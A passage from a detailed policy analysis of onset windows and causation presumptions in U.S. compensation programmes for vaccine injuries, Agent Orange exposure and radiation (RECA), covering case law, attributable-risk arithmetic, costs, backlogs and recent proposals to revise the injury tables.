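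The two versions of his illness differ little medically. The four-day difference mainly determines who loses when nobody can tell what caused the illness. It also gives him a strong reason to look for an earlier symptom. If he felt tingling in his feet on day 42 and the special master accepts that as the start of the syndrome, he gets the presumption even if the weakness began on day 45.

Whether causation is presumed depends on the vaccine as well as the date. In the Federal Circuit's *Winkler v. HHS* (2023), both sides agreed that the Table does not list Guillain-Barré syndrome for Tdap, a combined vaccine against tetanus, diphtheria and whooping cough. If the man had received Tdap instead of a flu vaccine, he would have had to prove causation even if his symptoms had begun on day 41.

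### Veterans and downwinders

A veteran whose disease is not on the VA's list, or appeared too late, can also try to prove directly that his service caused it. The Federal Circuit held in *Combee v. Brown* (1994) that the special rules for radiation claims did not prevent a veteran exposed to radiation from doing this. The same principle applies to herbicide claims.

Congress made this route somewhat easier in 2001. According to the U.S. Code's *Presumptions of service connection for diseases*, a veteran no longer needs to have a listed disease to be presumed exposed to the herbicide. A Vietnam veteran with an unlisted cancer therefore does not have to prove exposure, but he still has to connect the herbicide to the cancer. The VA must also decide in his favour when the evidence is evenly balanced, so he can win where an Off-Table vaccine claimant would lose. Reaching an even balance is hard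 because a doctor usually cannot distinguish a cancer caused by dioxin from any other.

RECA has no equivalent. A downwinder with kidney cancer gets no compensation under it, no matter how high the dose or how good the medical evidence, because the disease is not on the downwinder list. The woman whose thyroid cancer appeared three years and eleven months after she moved to Utah cannot use a doctor's opinion to make up for the missing thirteen months. A lawsuit against the government would probably fail on immunity, as *Allen* did.

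In return, people who qualify under RECA face no argument about other causes. The Justice Department can dispute only facts such as where they lived or whether they had a listed cancer. The VA can rebut the Agent Orange presumption with affirmative evidence to the contrary, or by showing that something else known to cause the disease happened to the veteran between leaving service and falling ill. Rebuttal is probably difficult for a disease such as diabetes, because the VA would need evidence about the particular veteran, not just about people his age.

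| | Vaccine Injury Act | Agent Orange Act | RECA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the government defeat a qualifying claim by proving another cause? | Yes, if it was the only substantial cause | Yes, with affirmative evidence | No |
| Can a claimant outside the rule prove causation? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who wins outside the rule if the evidence is evenly balanced? | The government | The veteran | Causation is not considered |

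### Claims that expire before anyone recognises the injury

A person injured by a vaccine has 36 months from the first symptom to file an Off-Table claim, and the deadline can pass before a doctor has identified the disease.

This happened to Melissa Cloer, a doctor who received three hepatitis B vaccinations between September 1996 and April 1997. About a month after the last one, she began to feel numbness in her left arm and electric-shock sensations down her back when she bent her head forward. A scan in 1998 showed damage in her central nervous system, and multiple sclerosis was one of several possible explanations. She did not receive even a provisional diagnosis of multiple sclerosis until November 2003, and she filed her claim in September 2005.

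Her lawyers argued that the time limit should run from the diagnosis, because she could not have brought a claim for a disease that no doctor had confirmed. The judge rejected this in the Court of Federal Claims' *Cloer v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2008), finding that the electric shocks in 1997 were the first symptom, even if doctors could only recognise them as such in hindsight. The deadline had therefore passed in 2000, more than three years before the provisional diagnosis.

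The Federal Circuit kept this rule in 2011 and ruled against Cloer. It allowed special masters to extend the deadline in exceptional circumstances, such as fraud or duress, but not merely because the claimant was unaware that a vaccine might have caused the injury.

Counting from the first symptom works well for a disease that appears late and is easy to recognise, such as shingles, but badly for one that starts with vague symptoms and takes years to diagnose. An early symptom may bring the injury within the onset window, but it also makes the filing deadline earlier.

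The Act could instead have started the 36 months when a doctor first diagnosed the injury, or when the claimant could reasonably have connected it to the vaccine. Either rule would have been fairer to Cloer, but the deadline would then have depended on what she and her doctors knew or should have known, rather than on her symptoms. It would also have allowed older claims, for which records and memories are less reliable.

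### Shifting the burden or barring the claim

A window that only shifts the burden of proof can be fairly narrow, because people outside it can still try to prove causation themselves. HHS relied on this reasoning when it tightened the Table's definition of encephalopathy. A limit that bars claims has to be more generous, because anyone it wrongly excludes has no other way to prove their case. RECA's two-year minimum for leukaemia is generous enough.

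A bar costs less to administer, because RECA staff can reject a late application or an unlisted disease without hearing from an expert. Any system that lets people prove or dispute causation will have some cases that take years. Althen applied in March 2000, and the Federal Circuit rejected the government's appeal against her award in July 2005. White applied in October 2020, and the Federal Circuit issued its final opinion in December 2025. These two cases were probably slower than most because they went through several rounds of review.

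The second route also depends on the available evidence. A man whose Guillain-Barré syndrome began on day 45 can use research on similar cases that began a few days earlier. Under the old 30-year limit, a veteran whose lung cancer appeared 31 years after he left Vietnam could in principle still prove that the herbicide had caused it, but almost no study had followed exposed people for that long. Although the limit removed only the presumption, it was probably close to a complete bar for him.

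## How many cases a fixed window gets wrong, and what it saves

A programme with an onset window can mistakenly pay for a background case that happened to begin inside the window, or mistakenly refuse someone whose injury the exposure caused but whose first symptom came too early or too late. A longer window reduces wrongful refusals but increases payments for background cases. Usually nobody can tell whether the exposure caused a particular claimant's injury, but it is often possible to estimate how many injuries it caused and how many are background cases.

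### The share of cases due to the exposure

The estimate starts from the relative risk, or RR, which is the rate of a disease among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. If 30 in every million exposed people fall ill, compared with 10 in every million others, the RR is 3. Ten of the 30 cases would have occurred anyway, so two thirds are due to the exposure. In general:

Share due to the exposure = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

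This is another form of the probability of causation formula, because the excess relative risk is RR − 1. An RR of 2 gives a share of 50%.

Courts often treat a relative risk (RR) above 2 as meeting the "more likely than not" standard because it means that more than half of the cases in the exposed group are due to the exposure, so a claimant picked at random from the group probably has one of them. This holds only if the claimant resembles the people in the study. In Norma Jean Pollitt's group, 47% of cases were due to the exposure, but she was exposed at an age when the risk was much higher than average.

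In *Epidemiology, Justice, and the Probability of Causation* (2000), Sander Greenland and James Robins objected to the shortcut. The formula counts only extra cases, so it leaves out people who would have developed the disease eventually but developed it sooner because of the exposure. Suppose ten workers at a factory would fall ill each year anyway, and a chemical brings every case forward by one year. After an initial jump, the factory still has ten cases a year. A researcher who studied the fifth year would find an RR of 1 and a share of zero, although the chemical made all ten workers ill a year early.

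So the true share can be higher than the formula suggests, and the rates alone aren't enough to calculate how much higher. A court that requires an RR above 2 may refuse people whose disease the exposure probably brought on. This argument is logically valid, and it matters most for diseases that become common with age, such as cancer. But it doesn't show that the true share is usually much higher, and studies can also overstate the RR. A legislature would also have to decide whether to pay someone who got cancer a year early as much as someone who would never have had it without the exposure.

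### Forty days or a year

The entry for Guillain-Barré syndrome after a flu vaccine shows how much the length of a window matters. Its window lasts 40 days, from day 3 to day 42. Suppose that 100 million people get the vaccine, that 1.5 in every 100,000 people get the syndrome each year for other reasons, and that the vaccine causes one or two cases per million people, all within the window.

At the background rate, these people have 1,500 cases a year, or about 4.1 a day. A 40-day window contains about 164 of these background cases, along with the 100 to 200 that the vaccine caused. A one-year window contains all 1,500 background cases but no additional cases caused by the vaccine. The table shows the same calculation with a lower background rate.

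| Background rate per year | Window | Background cases | Caused cases | Share due to the vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 per 100,000 | 40 days | 164 | 100 to 200 | 38% to 55% |
| 1.5 per 100,000 | 1 year | 1,500 | 100 to 200 | 6% to 12% |
| 1 per 100,000 | 40 days | 110 | 100 to 200 | 48% to 65% |
| 1 per 100,000 | 1 year | 1,000 | 100 to 200 | 9% to 17% |

The assumption about extra cases is reasonable, since Lasky and colleagues found about one per million and Salmon and colleagues found 1.6. The background rate of 1.5 per 100,000 a year may be too high. HHS's figure of 3,000 to 4,000 American cases a year works out at about 1 per 100,000, and Lasky's team used about 0.76 for adults. On the other hand, the syndrome is more common in older people, who are more likely to have a flu vaccine. At the lowest of these rates, the vaccine would account for 55% to 71% of the cases in the 40-day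 window.

It is therefore unclear whether the vaccine caused most of the illnesses that qualify under this entry. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from two rates that look small and precise. It is much clearer that a one-year window would be a bad idea, because background cases would make up more than three quarters of the total under any of these assumptions.

A drafter should choose where a window ends by looking at what the last few weeks add, rather than at the average share. Suppose the vaccine caused another ten cases in the six weeks after day 42. Extending the window to include them would also bring in about 173 background cases, or about 17 for every case the vaccine caused. Keeping the limit at 42 days would deny those ten people the presumption, though they could still bring an Off-Table claim.

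The difference in cost is large too. HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026), from the HHS agency that runs the vaccine programme, records 1,037 awards in the 2025 fiscal year, worth about $138,000 each on average. At that price, the 164 background cases in the 40-day window would cost about $23 million. The 1,500 in the one-year window would cost about $207 million, more than the programme awarded that year for every injury and every vaccine. (The real bill would be lower, because some people would recover within six months and others would never file.)

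Many people who develop Guillain-Barré syndrome after a flu vaccine may never file a petition, in which case the programme never considers their onset dates. Manufacturers distributed about 2.7 billion doses of flu vaccine in the United States from 2006 to 2024. If the rates in the first row of the table applied throughout, between 7,200 and 9,900 people would have developed the syndrome within the 40-day window. Of the petitions filed in those years, the programme has compensated 8,289 that named flu vaccine first, but these cover every kind of injury, and a large part of its work concerns shoulder injuries. This suggests that many people with the syndrome never filed, though the comparison is rough because the syndrome joined the Table only in 2017.

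### When a rule is worth its mistakes

*Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow, gives the usual argument for accepting a rule that may be wrong about half the people it pays. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, because the legislature decides in advance what counts as too fast. A ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards. A rule takes more work to write, since someone has to study the question first, but it takes less work to apply, and people can more easily find out how the law applies to them. So a rule is worth writing when many similar cases will arise.

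If reviewing the science and writing a Table entry cost $2 million more than leaving the question to special masters, and the entry then saved $20,000 in legal and expert fees on each claim, it would pay for itself after 100 claims. The vaccine programme has decided 9,675 petitions filed from 2006 to 2024 that named flu vaccine first, so an entry for a common injury after that vaccine could easily recover its cost. It has decided only 347 that named the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, for all injuries together, so the window for encephalopathy after measles vaccine probably saves very little.

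A fixed window saves money, but a case-by-case standard may produce fewer mistakes if hearings can reveal anything useful. For most people with Guillain-Barré syndrome after a flu vaccine, no test can distinguish a vaccine case from a background case, so two expensive experts may add little to what the special master can learn from the Table. Ronald White's case was different because he had a documented infection. A rebuttable presumption suits this mix of cases fairly well because it lets the government spend money on those where there is evidence to find.

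Kaplow also warned against comparing a crude rule with a sophisticated standard. Rules can be complicated too. The formula for nuclear weapons workers is a rule that uses dose, age, sex and type of cancer, while eligibility under RECA depends only on place, time and diagnosis. The formula is probably much better at identifying the cancers that radiation caused, but someone has to reconstruct each worker's dose. RECA is cheap to administer as much because it is simple as because it is a rule.

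### Claims, approvals and costs

If Kaplow is right, the programme with the simplest test should have the fewest disputes. The RECA figures in the Department of Justice's *Awards to Date 08/28/2026* (2026) partly support this. The table compares them with HRSA's figures for the vaccine programme since 1988.

| | Vaccine programme, to 1 August 2026 | RECA claims before July 2025 | RECA claims since July 2025, to 28 August 2026 |
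|---|---|---|---|
| Claims filed | 30,096 | 57,081 | 51,709 |
| Claims decided | 26,670 | 57,079 | 9,796 |
| Approved, as a share of those decided | 50% | 75% | 99.5% |
| Total awards | $5.0 billion | $2.7 billion | $681 million |
| Average award | $378,000 | $64,000 | $70,000 |

The 99.5% approval rate, with 46 refusals in almost 10,000 decisions, will probably fall, because the department had decided only 19% of the new claims by then. Claims with complete documents are the quickest to approve, and difficult claims are more likely to be among the 41,913 still waiting.

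Earlier RECA claimants did less well, even though they did not have to prove causation either. The department refused 16% of downwinders, 38% of uranium miners and 41% of people who said they took part in a test. Miners had to prove a dose until 2002, which may explain some of their refusals. Even under a simple rule, claimants need documents and can fail to prove a year of work.

The vaccine programme's 50% is misleading in the other direction. About a third of its dismissals came in the 2011 and 2012 fiscal years, apparently because thousands of claims that vaccines had caused autism ended then. In the first ten months of the 2026 fiscal year, 84% of decided petitions succeeded.

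Payments for legal fees and costs rose from 4% of the vaccine programme's outlays in the 1992 fiscal year to 31% in 2025. Most of this change is due to smaller awards rather than more litigation. The average award fell from about $727,000 to $138,000, while legal payments per successful claim roughly doubled, which was less than the rise in consumer prices. Still, a programme that spends this much of its money on lawyers is not the cheap one that Congress wanted, and HRSA's figures leave out what the government spends on its own lawyers and medical reviewers.

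The Agent Orange list is harder to test in this way because its claims go through the VA's ordinary disability system. The Congressional Research Service lists presumptions as one of five ways to establish service connection in that system, so an approval rate for all VA claims would not show how well presumptions work. In the same 2014 report, it noted that a growing proportion of disability compensation depended on presumptions, so they decide many claims.

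In GAO's figures for the three conditions with a one-year limit, more than nine in ten of the Vietnam veterans whose claims the VA decided got no benefits for these conditions. On Kaplow's argument, a clear rule should help people judge whether a claim is worth making, but the VA still had to process all those claims, so the strict time limit did not save it that work. Many veterans may not have known about the limit, and a disabled veteran loses little by applying.

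### Table claims, Off-Table claims and settlements

The best test of an onset window would compare claims just inside it with claims just outside. The vaccine programme's statistics do not allow this, because HRSA classifies successful claims by how they ended:

| How the claim succeeded (petitions filed 2006 to 2024) | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HHS conceded that the person should receive compensation | 4,010 | 36% |
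| A special master or judge decided for the claimant | 534 | 5% |
| The two sides settled | 6,506 | 59% |

HHS can concede a claim because it matches the Table or because the evidence shows that the vaccine probably caused an unlisted injury. HRSA counts both kinds of concession together, and it combines court decisions in the same way. A settlement involves no finding. If the man with Guillain-Barré syndrome settles his claim, the statistics will be the same whether his symptoms began on day 41 or day 45, although he would probably have to accept less money if they began on day 45.

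More recent figures suggest that settlements are becoming less dominant. Pearlman (2025), in *Report from the Department of Justice*, counted 1,452 successful claims between June 2024 and November 2025. HHS conceded 592 of them, or 41%, and just under half ended in a settlement. The Table entries added in 2017 may have contributed to this shift, because they gave HHS a simple reason to concede common injuries.

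Comparing vaccines gives a rough idea of the Table's effect. HHS conceded 33% of flu vaccine petitions, and 86% succeeded in some way. For the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine, it conceded 7%, and 25% succeeded. The Table lists Guillain-Barré syndrome for flu vaccine but has no comparable entry for HPV vaccine beyond injuries common to most injections. The Table cannot explain the whole difference. The evidence for many HPV claims may be weaker, and HRSA counts withdrawn petitions as dismissed, and many claimants withdrew theirs to sue the manufacturer.

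Hannah Bruesewitz developed seizures and severe developmental delays after a series of diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus injections as a baby. Her family filed a claim one month after new rules removed lasting seizure disorders from the Table, so they had to prove causation, and they failed. The Supreme Court later ruled out their claim that the manufacturer had designed the vaccine badly (Roller 2013, *Strong Medicine*). Under the old Table, the government might still have defeated the family's first claim, but only by proving another cause.

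The family argued that the programme's limits on evidence made causation nearly impossible to prove. A claimant has no automatic right to demand documents or question witnesses before a hearing. Roller examined more than 1,500 decisions and concluded that these limits did not significantly burden most claimants, because special masters usually considered large amounts of evidence and did not seem to block requests for more. He made an exception for newer products whose effects scientists did not yet understand well. His findings are more reassuring about fairness than about cost. Congress limited the evidence to keep cases quick and affordable, but Roller found that in practice the cases resembled those in compensation schemes without such limits.

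### Delay and litigation in the vaccine programme

Critics of the vaccine programme can point out that it has had fixed windows since it began and has never been fast. The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) reports that Congress gave special masters 365 days to decide a claim in 1986. By 1989 Congress was worried that proceedings were becoming too formal and adversarial, and it cut the time to 240 days. It also let claimants withdraw and sue if the special master missed the deadline. A 2014 GAO study found that petitions filed since 1999 had taken five and a half years on average, and only about 24% had finished within two years.

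HRSA now says that claims take two to three years on average. Settlements are no faster, although they are supposed to save time. The 710 settlements that Pearlman counted took 945 days on average, and the slowest took ten years. The median was 777 days, more than three times the 240-day limit.

The older figures are high partly because of unusual events. The autism claims produced a huge caseload, and HHS added six vaccines to the programme in the same period. Without the autism claims, GAO's average was about three and a half years. Those claims had little to do with the windows, because autism was not on the Table.

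Another reply is that the programme has too few people to decide its cases. The law allows only eight special masters. About 3,400 petitions were undecided in August 2026, and the programme decided 1,307 in the 2025 fiscal year. At that rate, the backlog would take more than two and a half years to clear, and the programme would have to reduce it to about 860 to decide a typical claim in 240 days. The Congressional Research Service's options include more special masters and more money for the Justice Department and HRSA. It also suggests extending or removing the deadline, which would end the breach of the law but wouldn't speed up any claims.

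Defenders can also argue that an ordinary lawsuit would be worse, which is a good defence of the programme as a whole but not much of one for the windows. In a lawsuit, a plaintiff would usually have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault as well as that the vaccine caused the injury, and could end up paying a lawyer out of the award. Under the programme, even an Off-Table claimant doesn't have to prove fault.

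Claimants' lawyers have their own reasons to keep litigating. GAO found in 2014 that people rarely used their right to withdraw after 240 days, but many have since waited out the 240 days and withdrawn to join a large lawsuit over Gardasil, an HPV vaccine, which is the kind of litigation the programme was meant to replace. One special master noted that a single lawyer had filed and then withdrawn about 320 petitions.

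Having officials decide claims instead of special masters would not necessarily help. Officials in a separate federal programme for vaccines and drugs used in emergencies had found only 149 of 8,004 decided claims eligible by June 2026, or fewer than 2%, and another 6,756 claims were still waiting, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Some claimants had not sent the required medical records, so the difficulty of proving a cause does not fully explain the low rate.

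The government's freedom to contest a presumption probably matters more than who decides the claim. In 2018 Washington State adopted a rebuttable presumption to make claims easier for people who fell ill after working at Hanford, a former nuclear weapons plant. ProPublica's *Nuclear Weapons Waste Made Workers Sick* reports that workers filed 102 new claims in about three and a half years, and that the federal Department of Energy did not recommend approving any of them. The state approved 75%, and the department appealed all but seven of those approvals. The department has spent nearly $12 million on outside lawyers and experts to fight the state claims. A defendant with enough money and little to lose can keep contesting the cause for years, even when a presumption puts the burden of proof on the defendant.

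RECA's conclusive presumption avoids this dispute, but the programme still has a backlog. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Radiation Compensation Program Awards Top $1 Billion* (2026), people had filed more than 67,000 claims under the revived law by 17 November 2026, and the Justice Department had approved more than 14,000. It had approved just over 50 a day since late August, about twice its earlier pace. To clear the roughly 53,000 undecided claims before its duties under the Act end on 31 December 2028, the department would have to decide about 68 a day, even if nobody else applied. New claims were arriving at about 190 a day.

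## Revising a window or a disease list

The new RECA claims became possible in July 2025, when Congress revived and rewrote the Act, which only Congress could do. The vaccine and veterans' lists are easier to change because a cabinet secretary can amend them by regulation.

| | Vaccine Injury Table | VA disease lists | RECA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change it | Health secretary or Congress | VA secretary or Congress | Congress only |
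| Steps before a change | 90 days for the advisory commission, then a public hearing and 180 days for comments | Public notice, review of the evidence, a recommendation to the secretary, then a regulation | An Act of Congress |
| Effect on older cases | Can reopen injuries up to eight years old | Can bring back payments on some refused Agent Orange claims | Depends on the amendment |

### How each list changes

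According to HHS's April 2021 notice on shoulder injuries, the Advisory Commission on Childhood Vaccines gets 90 days to comment before the Secretary publishes a proposal, and the public gets 180 days afterwards. Even an uncontroversial change therefore takes about nine months. The commission can only advise. *CDC's Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) says that courts can probably review the result.

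The PACT Act of 2022 created a standing procedure for revising the list of diseases linked to veterans' toxic exposures. At least once a year, the VA announces which exposures and diseases it plans to examine and invites comments. Its staff assess the evidence and make a recommendation, which the Secretary must accept or reject within a set time. In January 2025 the VA added several leukaemias and urinary cancers for veterans of the Gulf War and later conflicts.

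RECA has no such procedure, so its mistakes can last a long time. The National Research Council criticised the boundaries of the downwind area in 2005, but Congress did not redraw them for 20 years. The apparent copying error that excludes children with leukaemia near Manhattan Project waste will remain until Congress amends the Act.

### The 1995 cuts to the Vaccine Injury Table

The first big revision of the Table, effective 10 March 1995, made it much narrower. HHS removed lasting seizure disorders after pertussis vaccine, tightened the definition of encephalopathy and shortened the window for anaphylaxis. It also added chronic arthritis after rubella vaccine.

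The new rules applied to petitions filed after that date, even if the injury was older. Suppose two babies had their first seizures the day after a pertussis vaccination in 1993, and both developed lasting epilepsy. If one family filed in February 1995, the law presumed that the vaccine was the cause unless the government proved otherwise, but if the other filed in April, it had to prove causation itself. Hannah Bruesewitz's family also had to prove causation under the new rules, and it lost its case.

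Claimants challenged the rule in court, and the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld it in *O'Connell v. Shalala* (1996). In *Terran v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (1999), the Federal Circuit rejected the argument that, under the Constitution, only Congress could alter a Table it had written. The 1986 Act had authorized the Secretary to revise the original Table.

The scientific case for the cuts was reasonable but not conclusive at the time. In 1991 the Institute of Medicine had found too little evidence that pertussis vaccine caused permanent neurological damage. Its second review, in 1994, gave more support to the claims of children who had a serious neurological illness within seven days of the vaccine. Genetic evidence later strengthened the government's position. In 2006 Samuel Berkovic and colleagues studied 14 patients whose severe epilepsy had begun soon after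 a vaccination and found that 11 had a mutation in a single gene that causes such epilepsy. The vaccine may still have triggered the first seizure in some of them, but it is unlikely to have caused the lifelong disease.

The seizure entry therefore probably presumed the wrong cause in many cases, and HHS could stop this without waiting for Congress. Some families who had relied on the original Table lost the presumption because they filed a few weeks late.

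### Shoulder injury, added in 2017 and nearly removed in 2021

HHS took five years to add shoulder injury to the Table and about a year to try to remove it:

| | Adding it | Removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Commission meetings that considered it | Five, from March 2012 to September 2014 | Two, in March and May 2020 |
| Written comments from the public | 14 | 763 |
| Time from the end of public comments to the final rule | Almost a year | Nine days |
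| Outcome | Took effect on 21 March 2017 | Withdrawn on 22 April 2021, one day before it would have taken effect |

Shoulder injuries now make up a large part of the programme's work, but HRSA's figures do not show how many people filed because of the new entry.

HHS argued for removal on the grounds that poor injection technique causes the injury, rather than the vaccine itself. It said the programme should therefore not pay, and the injured person should sue the nurse or pharmacist. This argument had little to do with the 48-hour window. The Act's wording leaves some room for the argument, but whether the needle or the vaccine caused the damage makes little practical difference to the patient.

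The process was poor. HHS mailed the draft to each member of the commission separately and marked it confidential, and one member thought they were not allowed to discuss it. The draft was not on the agenda for the March meeting. No one from HHS came to the May meeting to explain the evidence, and the commission voted unanimously against the change. The notice of the public hearing appeared three days after the registration deadline it gave. HHS acknowledged that everyone who spoke at the hearing opposed the removal, but it finalised the rule in January 2021.

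The new administration withdrew it, citing the procedural failures and a fear that vaccinators who could be sued would be less willing to give injections during the COVID-19 campaign. HHS was as political here as when it proposed the removal, in that it had no new evidence about shoulders either time. But the withdrawal at least followed the advice of the commission and nearly all the public comments.

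It also helped that the rule had not taken effect, because HHS could then withdraw it after 30 days of comments. If the previous administration had finished the rule a few months earlier, restoring the entry would probably have required another 90 days for the commission and another 180 for the public.

### More than 300 new injuries

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, became health secretary in 2025. In March 2026 Aaron Siri, a vaccine-injury lawyer and longtime Kennedy ally, petitioned HHS to add more than 300 conditions to the Table. Axios' *HHS pressed to expand vaccine injury table* reports that Siri threatened to sue if HHS did not do so within 60 days.

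Siri argues that the law requires the Secretary to list injuries "associated with" a vaccine, a lower standard than causation. Veterans won a similar argument about dioxin in 1989, but the Agent Orange Act still required the evidence for an association to be at least as strong as the evidence against it. Richard Hughes, a lawyer who opposes the petition, reads it as proposing a far lower standard than that, under which an injury would go on the Table merely because the federal government had considered it, whatever the government had concluded.

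If that reading is right, the 135 links for which the 2012 review and its follow-up found inadequate evidence would all qualify under the petition, and so would the five that the experts rejected, including the one between MMR vaccine and autism.

A group of public health and administrative law scholars asked Kennedy to refuse the petition. They pointed out that it relies mainly on the 2012 review, which HHS has already examined at length, and on manufacturers' package inserts, which do not establish causation. George Washington University's *Public Health Law and Policy Experts Urge Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr* (2026) also describes their concern that hundreds of new entries would attract a huge number of unjustified claims, and that people with good claims would have to wait behind them. There are only eight special masters, so this is a serious objection even to entries with some evidence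 behind them.

Kennedy had not granted the petition by early October, when the Table still listed 14 injuries. But that month HHS opened a clinic for people who report health problems after vaccination, and The Straits Times reports a proposal to pay doctors for reporting suspected injuries. These steps could reveal real injuries that doctors now overlook. They will also produce many reports of illnesses that followed a vaccine by coincidence, and no one can separate these from real injuries by counting reports.

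### What adding autism could cost

One new entry could do more damage than the other 300. In September 2025 Andrew Downing, a senior adviser at HHS, said that a team there was looking for the best way to "capture" autism cases within the vaccine injury compensation programme. Peter Grossi, who teaches law at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated the cost in The Regulatory Review's *Stress-Testing Proposals to Add Autism to the VICP* (2026), counting only profound autism, the most disabling form.

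New cases would require more than $30 billion in awards each year, about six times the total the programme has awarded since 1988. Its trust fund has $4.7 billion. Under the ordinary filing deadline, children who already have a diagnosis would add a one-off cost of almost $100 billion, roughly three years of claims at the annual rate. If the court allowed claims for injuries up to eight years old, as the Act provides after some revisions, the one-off cost would rise to $250 billion, roughly eight years of claims.

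These figures are a worst case, not a forecast of any particular rule, because they assume that every child with profound autism would file and win. Even a much narrower entry would be unaffordable. The whole fund is less than 5% of $100 billion and about 2% of $250 billion, so Grossi concludes that paying 2% to 5% of these children would exhaust it. He also notes that HHS has never credited a study showing that vaccines cause autism.

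HHS could pay for autism without adding it to the Table. The Table already lists encephalopathy, and a seizure is often the first sign. Many children with profound autism have had seizures, but most do not qualify now because the definition is strict and the onset windows are short. More of them would qualify under a looser definition or longer windows.

The effect of a longer window is easy to underestimate, because children receive some vaccines several times. The usual schedule has five doses of pertussis vaccine, so a three-day window covers about 15 days of a child's life. A 30-day window would cover about 150. Ten times as many unrelated seizures would fall inside it if seizures were spread evenly over time. (They are not, since they are more common at some ages than others, but the increase would still be large.)

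Grossi proposes that HHS test any such change on real records before sending it to the commission. A federal survey includes about 750 eight-year-olds with profound autism and a history of seizures or similar episodes. HHS could count how many would qualify under the current rules and how many under the proposed ones. The same method would work for any injury with good records and would have been useful for Guillain-Barré syndrome.

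### A table for COVID-19 vaccines

COVID-19 vaccines are not on the Vaccine Injury Table, so people who blame them for an injury must use the separate emergency programme. That programme requires someone without a listed injury to provide compelling medical and scientific evidence that the vaccine directly caused the harm (Congressional Research Service, *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries*).

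The programme has its own injury tables, but the eCFR's *Injury Tables* showed only two in August 2026. The pandemic flu table gives Guillain-Barré syndrome the same window as the main Table, 3 to 42 days. The smallpox table's windows include 21 days for inflammation of the heart after vaccines made with a live virus that can multiply in the body.

HHS planned to propose a COVID-19 table in November 2026 and take comments until January 2027, according to CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program*. It is unclear whether HHS kept to the November date. HHS named no injuries or onset windows in its notice of the plan. Myocarditis, a form of heart inflammation, is an obvious candidate because the vaccines carry a small risk of it, especially for young men. The 21-day limit for smallpox vaccine would be a poor basis for the COVID-19 limit, since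 the vaccines work differently and there is plenty of direct evidence on COVID-19 vaccines.

Claimants will have to wait for a COVID-19 table in any case. HHS proposed the smallpox table in October 2020, and it took effect 11 months later, in September 2021, according to HHS's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program* (2021). At the same pace, a COVID-19 table proposed in November 2026 would take effect in about October 2027, more than six years after many of the injuries.

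The delay matters more for old cases than for new ones. The programme's one-year filing deadline runs from the date of vaccination, so most people vaccinated in 2021 had to file by 2022. A new table gives people whose injuries match it another year to file. *RFK Jr. to Create COVID Vaccine Injury Table* (tdefender, 2026) reports that Erica Samp, whose claim the programme refused in 2024, sued HHS in May 2026 to force it to produce a table. Her lawyers argue that the law has required one all along. She claims for encephalopathy, among other injuries, so a table that listed only myocarditis would not help her.

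Unlike the main Table's programme, this one also doesn't let claimants ask a court to review its decisions. Hughes told reporters that Kennedy might adopt a scientifically unsound table and then argue that courts could not review that either. He still saw a benefit in having a table, according to Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table* (2026). The law requires compelling and reliable evidence for each listed injury, but that standard offers much less protection if nobody can enforce it.

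### Which old cases benefit

When HHS adds an injury to the main Table, people who were too late to claim may get another chance. They have two years from the change to file, if the injury occurred no more than eight years before it. Someone who has already lost a claim can file again. The shoulder entry shows how this works:

| Shoulder injury began | Ordinary filing deadline | Last day to file after the 2017 change |
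|---|---|---|
| February 2009 | February 2012 | None; the injury was more than eight years old |
| June 2010 | June 2013 | 21 March 2019 |
| January 2017 | January 2020 | January 2020, the ordinary deadline |

The eight-year limit is arbitrary, but some limit is sensible. Old records are harder to check, and if claimants could reopen cases of any age, the cost of each new entry would be almost impossible to predict.

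Veterans exposed to Agent Orange have a more generous rule. New veterans' benefits usually start no earlier than the law or regulation that creates them. But the 1989 decision in *Nehmer* led to a 1991 settlement in which the VA agreed to revisit claims it had already refused. Suppose a Vietnam veteran filed a claim for ischaemic heart disease in 1995 and the VA refused it. When the VA listed the disease in 2010, it had to reopen his claim and pay him from 1995. If he had died, his family could receive the money. The VA paid billions of dollars in back benefits for the diseases it added in 2010.

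*Nehmer* removes one incentive for the VA to delay listing a disease. The VA would otherwise save money for every year of delay, but under *Nehmer* it eventually pays for those years, at least to veterans who had already filed claims. A veteran who never applied because he knew his disease was not listed gets nothing for the years before the listing. The rule therefore rewards veterans who filed claims that had no chance at the time, although the VA would rather not receive such claims. It also makes a new listing more expensive, so it could discourage the VA from adding a disease when the evidence is close.

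RECA pays a fixed sum, so it has no back payments to calculate. If the Justice Department refused a man's claim in 2003 because his county in northern Utah was outside the downwind area, he can resubmit it now that the whole state qualifies. He would get the current $100,000, but he must apply by the end of 2027.

### Deadlines that have to be renewed

RECA has already expired once, in June 2024, when its authority to accept claims ran out. The Senate had passed a bill to extend and expand the programme that March, but the House never voted on it, and nobody could file for about 13 months. The programme stopped because Congress did not agree on a bill in time, not because new scientific evidence had made downwinders' claims less credible.

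The same thing could happen after 31 December 2027. A bipartisan House bill introduced in 2026 would extend the programme for another 15 years, raise the maximum payment to $150,000 and cover more places, including Guam. Exchange Monitor's *House bill would broaden RECA eligibility, raise compensation and extend program* (2026) reports that it would also let claimants use sworn statements to prove where they lived or worked when government records are missing. This would help people in rural and tribal communities, although statements about the 1950s are hard to check.

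The bill would also create a procedure for adding new groups of claimants without a separate law each time, which would bring RECA closer to the vaccine and veterans' systems. The procedure might correct omissions sooner, but it would also move the argument over boundaries from Congress to whoever ran it.

The VA repeatedly extended the onset deadline for veterans of the 1991 Gulf War. Many came home with fatigue, pain and other symptoms that doctors could not explain, and in 1994 Congress let the VA compensate them for undiagnosed illnesses. The VA first required the illness to appear within two years of leaving the region. In 1997 it replaced this limit with a fixed date, 31 December 2001, and later extended that date five years at a time, to the end of 2006, 2011, 2016, 2021 and finally 2026.

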